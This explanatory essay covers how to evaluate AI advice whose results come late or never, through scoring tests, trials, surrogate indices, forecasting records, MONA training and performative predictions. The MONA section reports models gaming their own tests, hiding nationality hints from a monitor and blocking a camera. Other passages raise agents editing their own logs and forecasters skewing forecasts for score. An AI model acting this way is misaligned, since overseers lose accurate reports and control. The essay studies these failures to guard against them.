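If a government plays safe whenever it disagrees with the opposition, nobody sees what the risky policy would have done. The opposition might be better informed and right in every disagreement, or the government might be better informed and the opposition wrong every time. Even a record of a million decisions couldn't show which is the case.

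### A test that works if both choose at once

The observer can do better when both sides are trying to win. Babichenko studies *scoring tests*, which score each decision based on the two choices and the observed result, then average the scores. He assumes that each side cares only about being judged the better informed.

In one test with two policies, the government and the other side each name a policy at the same moment. The government gains points equal to the benefit that follows if they name the same policy, and loses that many if they name different ones. It wins if its long-run average is zero or more.

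Suppose one policy is worth 3 and the other 1, and both sides know which is which. The government wants to match the opposition, so it can't be predictable. Its best strategy is to choose the better policy only a quarter of the time. If the opposition names the better policy, the government's average score is then

¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0

If the opposition names the worse policy, it is

−¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 0

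The government can therefore guarantee a score of zero and win, but to set those odds it has to know which policy is worth 3. If only the opposition knows and the government tosses a coin, the opposition can name the worse policy every time. Half the time the government picks the better policy and loses 3 points, and half the time it picks the worse one and gains 1, for an average of −1, which proves that the opposition knows more.

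It has done so by recommending the worse policy every time, so its recommendations are useless. The informed government also behaves badly, since it passes the test by choosing the better policy only a quarter of the time, for an average benefit of 1.5 when it could have had 3. If the better policy were worth 99, the government would choose it only once in 100 decisions.

Babichenko proves that some version of this problem is unavoidable. With two possible actions, no scoring test can both identify the better informed side and guarantee the decision-maker more than half of the achievable benefit. Tossing a coin already achieves half. Roughly, this is because a test can tell the two sides apart only if it forces the decision-maker to be unpredictable, and an unpredictable decision-maker often takes the worse action.

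The test may also need a very large number of decisions. The proof that covers a limited number of decisions requires at least 16/δ⁴ of them, where δ is the average number of points a less informed government loses per decision. That is 16 decisions when δ is 1, as in the coin-tossing example, and 160,000 when δ is 0.1. Fewer may be enough in practice, but no government makes close to 160,000 comparable decisions.

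### Why answering second ruins the test

An opposition usually hears the government's decision before responding, so under the matching test it can win without knowing anything, by disagreeing every time. If the government speaks second, it can win by agreeing every time.

Babichenko proves that no other scoring test solves this in general. Which policy is better depends on the results of both, but the score can depend only on the result of the policy the government adopted.

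There is a useful exception when the choice is whether to approve a risky project, everybody knows what rejecting it would yield, and the adviser has to speak first. The observer counts only the projects that go ahead. If the adviser opposed one of these projects, the adviser loses points when it does better than rejection would have and gains points when it does worse. A better informed government can show that it knows more by going ahead with the good projects that the adviser opposed. If the adviser is better informed, the government gains nothing on average by overruling it.

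The opposition may know that the government was wrong to reject a project, but it can't prove this, because nobody will see how the project would have gone. An AI adviser should therefore record its advice before the minister announces a decision.

The results also depend on the two sides communicating only through their choices. If both must forecast the result of the action taken, the observer can use a proper scoring rule to compare the forecasts, and the better informed side wins in the long run. A small extra reward for good results can then encourage the government to choose well. Babichenko concludes that the public should ask for forecasts about what the government will actually do, and remarks that astute politicians often prefer to talk about what would have happened otherwise.

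A government could also test only some of the time. It could play the matching game on decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and have an incentive to choose the best policy on all the others. Only 100 of the first 10,000 decisions would be tests, so the loss from bad choices would become negligible. This can identify the better informed side with near certainty, but it takes a very long run of decisions.

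### Overseeing policies that can be repeated

A randomised trial of a policy like AI tutoring shows the average effect and removes the adviser's reason to steer the choice. Some schools get the tutor and others don't, so the government sees a result for both options and can score both forecasts. The trial is a more acceptable form of Chen and colleagues' method, since the trial's lottery decides which schools go first instead of what the whole country does.

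A government could therefore ask an AI model to forecast the results of every trial before it starts, for both groups and for the weakest students separately. After 50 trials, the government would know a good deal about how well the model predicts the effects of that kind of policy. It would still need new trials when the product or the setting changes. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced the tutor's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the trial, and both models are now old.

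The government should also keep a comparison group for as long as it wants to keep learning. It will face pressure to give a successful tutor to everyone immediately, often for good reasons, but once everyone has it, nobody can measure whether it still works.

### Overseeing policies that happen once

The government can't average over many cases similar to the bank rescue, so it has to rely mainly on process oversight. Auditors can check the bank's losses and how much it owes to other banks, and critics can ask why the model predicts that a panic would spread. Much of this evidence exists before anyone spends the money.

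The government can also ask at least two advisers, preferably built on different models, to put their forecasts in writing before it decides. The forecasts should cover things that people can observe within months under either decision, such as how much money customers withdraw from other banks. Zero-sum payments would give the advisers less reason to steer the choice, provided they know roughly the same things. Someone independent should judge what happened. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) argues that advice may influence the decision, but an adviser's own report shouldn't influence the standard used to pay that adviser.

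If one adviser forecasts the months after the rescue much better than the other, the government learns which of them understands banks better, but not whether the rescue was the right choice. An adviser who correctly forecast that withdrawals would stay low may have been right because the rescue calmed depositors, or because they were never going to panic.

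## Strategies whose results take years to appear

Bank customers can withdraw their money within days, so some of an adviser's forecasts about a bank rescue can soon be checked. A coastal city preparing for the sea level of 2080 has to wait much longer to check the advice it receives. Suppose it asks an AI model in 2026 whether to build a sea wall or move its low-lying districts inland over several decades, and the model recommends the wall. Most of the officials who vote for the wall will have retired or died long before the sea reaches the height they are planning for.

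### Why waiting isn't enough

Even a finished flood wall isn't tested until a severe enough storm comes. If engineers design it for a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year, there is a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that no such flood comes in the first 30 years. A serious weakness could go unnoticed all that time.

Meanwhile, many other things affect how the city does. Say the wall adds 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of the city's income, because businesses feel safe enough to stay. Recessions, migration and luck push growth up or down by about 2 points in a typical year. If those shocks are independent from year to year, then after T years

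contribution of the wall = 0.2 × T

typical contribution of everything else = 2 × √T

After 25 years, the wall has added 5 points, while everything else has typically added or removed 10. The wall's contribution takes 400 years to become twice as large as the typical effect of everything else, even if somebody knows how fast income would have grown without the wall.

The city will also change the plan. It might raise the wall in 2035 after new measurements and drop one section in 2041 to save money. By 2080 nobody will have tested the plan of 2026, and if the city floods, the plan's defenders can blame the missing section. Medical researchers partly solve this problem by comparing all the patients they assigned to a treatment with all those they didn't, whether or not the patients kept to it. This tests the advice to start the treatment, but it requires many patients, so the same method can't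 be used on a single city.

Long-term strategies are even harder to verify when the adviser is an AI, because the model will probably be gone before the result arrives. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and retired it a year later. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, three weeks after Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which cites Ars Technica.

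A company that got a five-year plan from GPT-4 when the model was released in March 2023 will finish the plan in March 2028. The result may still show whether the plan was good, but it will be a poor guide to the models people are using by then, because newer models can be noticeably better. On ForecastBench, a test that scores forecasts of real events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.117 and a model tested a year later scored 0.102, where lower is better, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

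Replacing the model also makes it harder to attribute the plan to any one model. If the city consults the latest model at every revision and switches models every two years, 27 models will have contributed to the plan by 2080.

### Predicting the late result from early ones

The obvious remedy for a late result is a *surrogate*, an early measurement used in its place. One surrogate rarely captures everything that matters, so the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several into a *surrogate index*, which is a prediction of the late result. It takes three steps:

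1. Find older records that contain both the early measurements and the late result, and use them to work out a formula that predicts the late result.
2. Run a new trial and collect only the early measurements.
3. Apply the formula to everyone in the trial. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

Job training makes a better illustration than a sea wall because a government can run a trial of it. Suppose older records show that

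predicted earnings in year 10 = $20,000 + $12,000 if employed after one year + $3,000 if qualified after one year

In a new trial, 60% of the trained group have a job after one year and 50% have a qualification, compared with 50% and 30% of the untrained group. The average prediction is $28,700 for the trained group and $26,900 for the untrained group. This gives an estimated effect of $1,800 a year, nine years before anyone can measure the actual effect.

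*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this method. One is that the trial is a fair comparison, which random assignment ensures. The other two are harder to satisfy.

*Surrogacy* means that the training affects later earnings only through the early measurements. More exactly, once a person's early measurements and starting characteristics are known, knowing whether they had the training doesn't help predict their later earnings. Suppose the training steers people into a trade that will shrink, which lowers their earnings by an average of $2,500 a year by year 10. Neither early measurement reflects this loss, so the index still gives a gain of $1,800, but the true effect is a loss of $700.

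*Comparability* means that the early measurements predict the late result in the new trial as they did in the older records. If employers stop valuing the qualification, it no longer adds $3,000 and the true effect is $1,200.

Surrogacy can fail even when the training works entirely through jobs and qualifications. People who find work quickly may be more determined than others, and so would have earned more anyway. In that case, helping somebody into a job adds less than the $12,000 in the formula. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring this leads to overestimates and can even give the estimate the wrong sign. In its example, a change to an online service makes loyal users much more active but puts off users who were already thinking of leaving. Average activity rises, but more people cancel.

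Surrogate indices have nonetheless done well where there are plenty of finished cases to learn from. Athey and colleagues showed that a year and a half of data from a Californian job-training experiment would have been enough to estimate its effect on employment over nine years. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months, once the first month had passed. Using early revenue directly to choose which customers to target did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) concluded from 200 experiments at Netflix that running more tests, each shorter, was worth the loss in reliability.

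Netflix can check its index against hundreds of completed experiments. The city has no records of how walls perform at the sea level of 2080, so it would have to base its formula on data from walls in calmer conditions.

### Drugs that improved the early measure

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how badly a sensible surrogate measure can fail. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if their hearts produced many extra beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths.

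The trial enrolled heart-attack survivors whose extra heartbeats had already become less frequent on one of the drugs, then randomly gave them either that drug or a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo.

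The known link between extra heartbeats and death was real, but the drugs also harmed the heart in a way that counting extra beats didn't detect. More data on extra beats would only have made the drugs look better. Doctors found the harm within a few years of the trial's start because they counted deaths and had a placebo group. If the extra deaths had taken 30 years to appear, the drugs would have looked like a success for most of that time.

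An AI planner may be especially prone to this kind of failure. If it searches thousands of plans for the one with the best predicted early measurements, it will tend to find plans that improve the measurements without improving the result, wherever such plans are easier to find than ones that improve both.

### What long-range forecasters have managed

The city could instead look for an adviser with a good record of long-range forecasts, but such records are scarce. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, and few came with probabilities. Some were precise, but Open Philanthropy notes that the information needed to check a forecast can disappear, for example when a government agency stops measuring something reliably.

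The psychologist Philip Tetlock has some of the few usable records of long-range forecasts. His earlier work on political forecasts up to five years ahead found that experts on a subject struggled to beat experts from other fields, and that accuracy fell the further ahead they forecast. In 1988 and 1997 he also collected some forecasts for 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, after the last of the 25-year periods had ended. They chose to look at which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change, because forecasters had a reasonable chance on those questions.

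| | New nuclear powers | Border changes and secessions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the change happened within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Experts' average Brier penalty | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average Brier penalty | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Penalty for always giving the overall frequency of change | About 0.08 | About 0.13 |
| Estimated rise in penalty for each extra year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |

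The penalties are averages over forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups did better than someone who knew only how often such changes happen would have, so long-range forecasting isn't hopeless. Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, where errors also grew faster.

The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters on nuclear weapons counted as experts. The five cases of new nuclear powers involved only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because two of them appeared in both years' questions. Forecasters worked quickly, on a scale that forced them to round small probabilities to 0 or 10%, and 65% of their answers were 0.

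What happens over twenty-five years is also partly luck. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and the experts' lead grew. The lead disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war had happened.

### AI on questions that settle quickly

AI now forecasts about as well as the best people on ordinary questions about current events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. On questions from prediction markets, one system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

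Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the models keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with date from 2024. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

A contest with current human opponents had a similar result. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December 2026 that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 contest, four of them still outscored every individual bot.

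Forecasting records like those on ForecastBench build up quickly because the questions resolve quickly. A system reaches the benchmark's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits forecasts. If it had submitted 25-year forecasts in July 2026 instead, it would not appear until 2051.

Forecasters with a good record on short-term questions also misjudged AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds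 of important open problems.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, made the same mistake. He joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 94% by September.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more accurate forecasts. It reviews a survey by the website AI Digest, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters missed by the most on a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%. So forecasters did fairly well over one year on several tests, but worse over longer periods and on mathematics.

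Most of Todd's misses also share one assumption, that the faster progress since 2024 might not last, so a single error about the trend could produce many of them. Todd says he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards, which he could do because results kept arriving. Somebody planning for 2080 might hold a similar mistaken assumption for decades.

Long plans also depend on politics, which may be harder to predict than technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions from 2021, and judged that most of the technical predictions held up but most of the political and cultural ones did not.

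### A scored forecast is not a scored strategy

Suppose a model forecasts in 2026 that the sea level at a coastal city will rise by 50 centimetres by 2080, and it does. The forecast was correct, but it would have been equally correct whether the city built a sea wall or moved its people, so it doesn't show which was better. The model could also have left out a better option than either, such as restoring the marshes that used to absorb storms.

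A strategy depends on a conditional forecast for each option, and skill at ordinary forecasts may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts he spoke to expected steady improvement, but thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

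Even a good conditional forecast may not show a strategy's effect, because cities that build walls, like countries that rescue banks, may be the ones in most danger. One of the two responses Alexander describes is to have an AI forecast every combination of the other relevant conditions, then compare cases that differ only in whether the city builds a wall. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but feasible for an AI.

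The institute's researchers are also using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it, so they can observe both outcomes and score causal forecasts. They could use these scores to measure how much worse AI is at causal questions than at ordinary ones, but not to tell whether the gap is the same for a real city, which doesn't run on written rules as the game does.

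### Checking forecasts against one another

Some checks work without any outcome. If an adviser's probabilities contradict one another, at least one of them is wrong, and somebody can find that out today. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out a series of such tests. For instance, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1, and two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. For any two events P and Q,

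probability of P + probability of Q = probability of P or Q + probability of both

Here "P or Q" includes the case where both happen. Suppose the city's model gives these answers about the years before 2060:

- A storm floods the harbour district: 50%
- Insurers stop covering the harbour district: 40%
- At least one of these happens: 70%
- Both happen: 30%

Each number looks reasonable, but the first two add up to 90% and the last two to 100%. The errors must total at least 10 percentage points, so at least one of the four answers is off by 2.5 points or more. A model that treated its answers as fair betting odds would pay a total of $100 for two tickets, one worth $100 if at least one event happens and the other worth $100 if both do. It would also sell tickets with the same $100 payout on the flood and on the insurers, for $50 and $40. The tickets it buys and the tickets it sells pay out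 the same total in every case, so it would lose $10 whatever happens.

Long strategies offer many chances for this kind of mistake, because people are bad at combining risks over time. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. People may wrongly average the yearly figures to get 1%, or add them to get 100%.

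Passing these consistency checks is only weak evidence that a model's forecasts are accurate, although failing them is informative. A model that gives every flood a probability of zero and every dry year a probability of one passes them all. The city also can't use the checks to find out whether it asked about the wrong events.

### Scoring forecasters on one another's judgement

Another approach scores an answer against the judgment of careful people instead of the eventual outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and ask each forecaster to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and reason well, her best prediction of their median is her own best estimate of the truth.

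Karger and colleagues tested this on questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Some competed for a prize for accuracy, others for a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest could win only by lottery.

| Basis for the prize | Median error (lower is better) |
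|---|---|
| Closeness to the actual result | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Lottery | −0.34 |

Errors are standardised so that the lottery group's mean is 0. People predicting the panel were about as accurate as those predicting the result, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reason to try. On a secondary measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, those predicting the panel did slightly worse than those predicting the result.

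They then asked two teams of about a dozen top forecasters each how 13 policies or bundles of policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19, a counterfactual question that nobody could settle. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the same method for long-range scenarios.

The prize has a weakness, which is that it rewards agreement. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie win only if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could win by doing serious research and all saying 500 million, but also by doing none and all saying zero. Karger and colleagues show that one forecaster who always works hard can rule out the unresearched answer, provided the others know that such a forecaster is taking part and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number.

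Shared bias is harder to remove. In the paper's mathematical model, a forecaster cares about being right (with weight α) and about the prize (with weight π), and her best report is

(α × her own estimate + π × what she expects the others to say) ÷ (α + π)

If a forecaster thinks the wall has a 30% chance of failing, expects the others to say 20%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth, she will report 22.5%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are rarely badly biased, and that large teams will usually find the same evidence. But those records come mostly from short-range questions.

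Reciprocal scoring would be particularly easy for AI models to do well on without any insight, since two copies of one model could predict each other almost perfectly. The city would need models from different developers, and preferably some human forecasters.

### Rewarding steps without waiting for the result

Late results are also a problem for training AI to plan. If developers reward a model only when a long plan succeeds, the model may learn a plan that merely appears to succeed, through steps that nobody understood at the time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method called *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action with the highest value of

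reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + an overseer's approval of the action's prospects

The training is short-sighted (*myopic*) because it never credits an action with what happens later. Instead, the overseer looks ahead and judges how useful the step is likely to be. The model therefore gains nothing from preparing a trick that would succeed several steps later, even if the overseer would never notice it.

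Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small settings:

- *Writing software.* A model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but did better on thorough tests that it hadn't seen.
- *Judging loan applications.* A model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor missed it. With MONA, changing the nationality made no real difference to its decisions.
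- *Pushing boxes.* A simple agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in. With MONA, it pushed in one box, as intended.

These are demonstrations under favourable conditions. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is long out of date. In the software task, the researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.

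The approval must not depend on what happens afterward. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made, the hints about nationality returned. This is in tension with Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments, where raters judged advice better after they had seen a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues respond that hindsight helps against a single misleading answer but can reward tricks spread over several steps. They would rather keep foresight and use other methods against single misleading answers, which MONA doesn't prevent. A model trained with MONA can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good.

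Almost by definition, a model trained with MONA will earn less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way. It also won't learn good plans that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. MONA would probably never have taught it, which is the kind of loss Silver and Sutton object to in human prejudgement. Farquhar and colleagues think today's systems probably don't need MONA, and propose it for much more capable ones.

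In Go, giving up Move 37 is a loss, because the rules determine who won. With the sea wall, nobody could tell a brilliant step from a disastrous one until decades later. Giving up some brilliant steps therefore seems reasonable, as long as the overseers can judge ordinary ones. But if they wrongly believe that sea walls work, they will approve every step towards building one.

### Milestones, stopping rules and review

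Before building starts, the city can write down what should have happened by 2030, 2035 and 2040 if the plan is working. The best milestones are ones that a bad plan would probably miss. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good plan has a 90% chance of meeting a milestone. If a bad plan has an 80% chance of meeting it, meeting it raises the probability that the plan is good from 50% to only 53%. If a bad plan has only a 30% chance, the probability rises to 75%. How far the ground sinks under the first finished section is therefore probably a better test than whether the council has approved the budget, since a bad plan would be likely to get that approval too.

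The city should also decide in advance what would make it abandon the wall. It might stop if the harbour gauge shows the sea rising by more than 10 millimetres a year over a decade, or if the estimated cost doubles. These conditions have to allow for good plans that go badly at first. If the model predicts that trade through the port will fall by 10% during construction, its output in 2026 should include that prediction, so that a fall of that size won't end the project but a fall of 30% might.

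The conditions will need revising, because people will know more about the sea in 2040 than they do now. Whenever the city changes one, it should publish the old version, the new version and the reason. Otherwise the city could lower each target it misses without the public noticing.

Every five years or so, reviewers should ask whether the city would still choose the wall if it were starting today. They shouldn't come from the department that builds the wall, because its budget depends on the answer. They need the power to stop the project and money for a critic, which could be a newer AI model from a different developer.

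They also need a full record of the original advice, including the model version, the evidence it was given, the reasons for rejecting relocation and the forecasts for both options. The 2026 model almost certainly won't be available in 2040 to explain the advice, whereas a human consultant might be.

The city could build the wall in stages, as a government might release a gene drive, but this helps only if it also reserves enough land inland for the districts it might need to move.

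## Outputs that change how they are judged

Suppose the coastal city announces in 2027 that it will follow the model's advice and build the sea wall. Developers conclude that the harbour district is safe and put up 5,000 flats there. When reviewers revisit the plan in 2040, the wall protects twice as much property as the model had estimated, so it looks like an even better investment. But much of that property exists only because of the announcement. If the city had announced that it would move people inland, developers would have built there instead, reviewers would have found little worth protecting at the harbour, and that recommendation would have looked right too.

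The announcement changed the events that people later judged the advice by. Advice can also change the people who judge it. An AI agent may also be able to change the records, for instance by editing its own tests or log files, which is a reason for someone else to keep the records where the agent can't reach them.

### Forecasts that change the event

A *performative prediction* changes the probability of the thing it predicts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives two examples. A forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy things early, which pushes prices up and makes the forecast *self-fulfilling*. A forecast that one candidate will almost certainly win an election may keep that candidate's supporters at home and make the result closer, so the forecast is partly *self-defeating*.

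The function f(p) gives the true probability of an event after somebody publishes the forecast p. A forecast is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, meaning it is still accurate after people react to it.

An event can have several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI model forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is then

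f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

| Published forecast | True probability of a run afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

The newspaper would be right whether it published a 10% or a 90% chance of a run on the same bank on the same day. Checking its forecasts for a thousand such banks wouldn't help, because they would be perfectly calibrated either way, even though 100 banks would suffer runs in one case and 900 in the other.

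The Brier score doesn't favour the better outcome either, because the expected penalty is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. The newspaper would get the lowest expected penalty, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain. A model optimised only for its score would therefore give the forecast that is worst for the bank.

There may also be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%. In the paper's simplified version, distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to no wave, and any other forecast leads to a wave, so every forecast is wrong. This can happen only because the government's response jumps at 50%. If the true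 probability changes smoothly with the forecast, there is always at least one fixed point.

People may want a warning to turn out wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an AI to identify future risks hopes its predictions will be self-defeating. If a health agency scored its advisers only on accuracy, it would penalise one who warned of a wave of illness and thereby prevented it.

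### A better score for a worse forecast

Even when there is exactly one honest forecast, it may not get the best score. Suppose an AI model forecasts whether petrol stations in a town will run dry this weekend, and some drivers who read the forecast fill up early. After the forecast p, the true probability is

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p

The only fixed point is 40%, since 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.4. The expected Brier penalty for publishing p is

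f(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − f(p)) × p² = 0.3 − 0.35p + 0.5p²

This is lowest at p = 0.35. If the model publishes 35%, the true probability becomes 38.75%, so the forecast is 3.75 percentage points too low, even by the model's own calculation.

| Forecast | True probability | Penalty from chance | Penalty from error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.2400 |
| 35% | 38.75% | 0.2373 | 0.0014 | 0.2388 |

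The lower forecast calms some drivers, which makes the weekend slightly more predictable. This improves the model's score by more than the forecast's error lowers it. Someone checking how often the shortages occur would need about 1,300 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error.

For the Brier score, the best forecast strictly between 0 and 100% always satisfies

forecast − true probability = influence × (forecast − 0.5)

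where influence is how far the true probability moves for each point of change in the forecast. Here it is 0.25 × (0.35 − 0.5) = −0.0375. The error disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if the best forecast happens to be 50%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that other scoring rules have the same problem. For any strictly proper rule, they construct a case with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores better. They also find that when reactions are drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, a best-scoring forecast between the extremes has zero probability of being a fixed point. In simulations with five possible outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the truth.

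These results apply to a forecaster that knows how people will react and picks its forecast to get the best score. A model trained only on past events can't learn to do this from its scores, because its forecasts can't affect what has already happened. Hudson warns that the model might still pick forecasts this way once people use it, if it has learned to pursue good scores in general. The error is small when few people act on the forecast.

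### Attempts to repair the score

For events with only two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some scoring rules make the best forecast arbitrarily close to honest. But the rewards for accuracy then vary enormously. An expert might have to stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, and a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best forecast is close to honest. Even when a rule does achieve this, a forecaster facing several fixed points still prefers the highest or the lowest one, so the newspaper could be honest and still have a reason to cause a bank run.

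Chan adds audits. If an auditor penalises the petrol model by twice the squared distance between its forecast and the honest 40%, its highest-scoring forecast rises from 35% to 39%. Larger penalties bring it closer to 40% without reaching it. Giving the model a fixed reward and relying entirely on the audit would remove the incentive to misreport, but the auditor would have to know the honest answer, which would make the forecast unnecessary.

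Developers can also change how the model learns by letting it publish a forecast, seeing how often the event happens, and training it to predict that frequency as if its forecast had played no part. The petrol model might start at 0%, then move to 30%, 37.5% and 39.4%, and settle at 40%. This produces honest forecasts and removes the incentive to choose among fixed points. In the bank example, though, whether the bank is likely to survive depends on the forecast the developers happened to start with, because a model that starts at 50% will drift down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% will drift up to 90%.

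### Accurate models that harm patients

Medicine has many models that predict patient outcomes, and doctors sometimes use them to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how using such a model can hurt patients even though it still predicts well.

In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

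Put some numbers on this. Say there are 100 patients of each kind:

| | Survivors before the model | Survivors after the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 (treated) | 70 of 100 (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 (treated) | 20 of 100 (untreated) |

The usual measure of such a model is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. This rose from 65% before the hospital used the model to 75% afterwards, so the model looks better even though twenty more people have died.

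The hospital might notice that the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. It would normally respond by updating the model on recent data. The updated model will predict 20%, which is correct as long as nobody treats these patients. Doctors who read that prediction will feel even surer that treatment is pointless.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in this ranking measure means in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody:

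| Whom doctors treat after consulting the model | Whom they treated before | If the ranking improves | If the ranking gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a poor outlook | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
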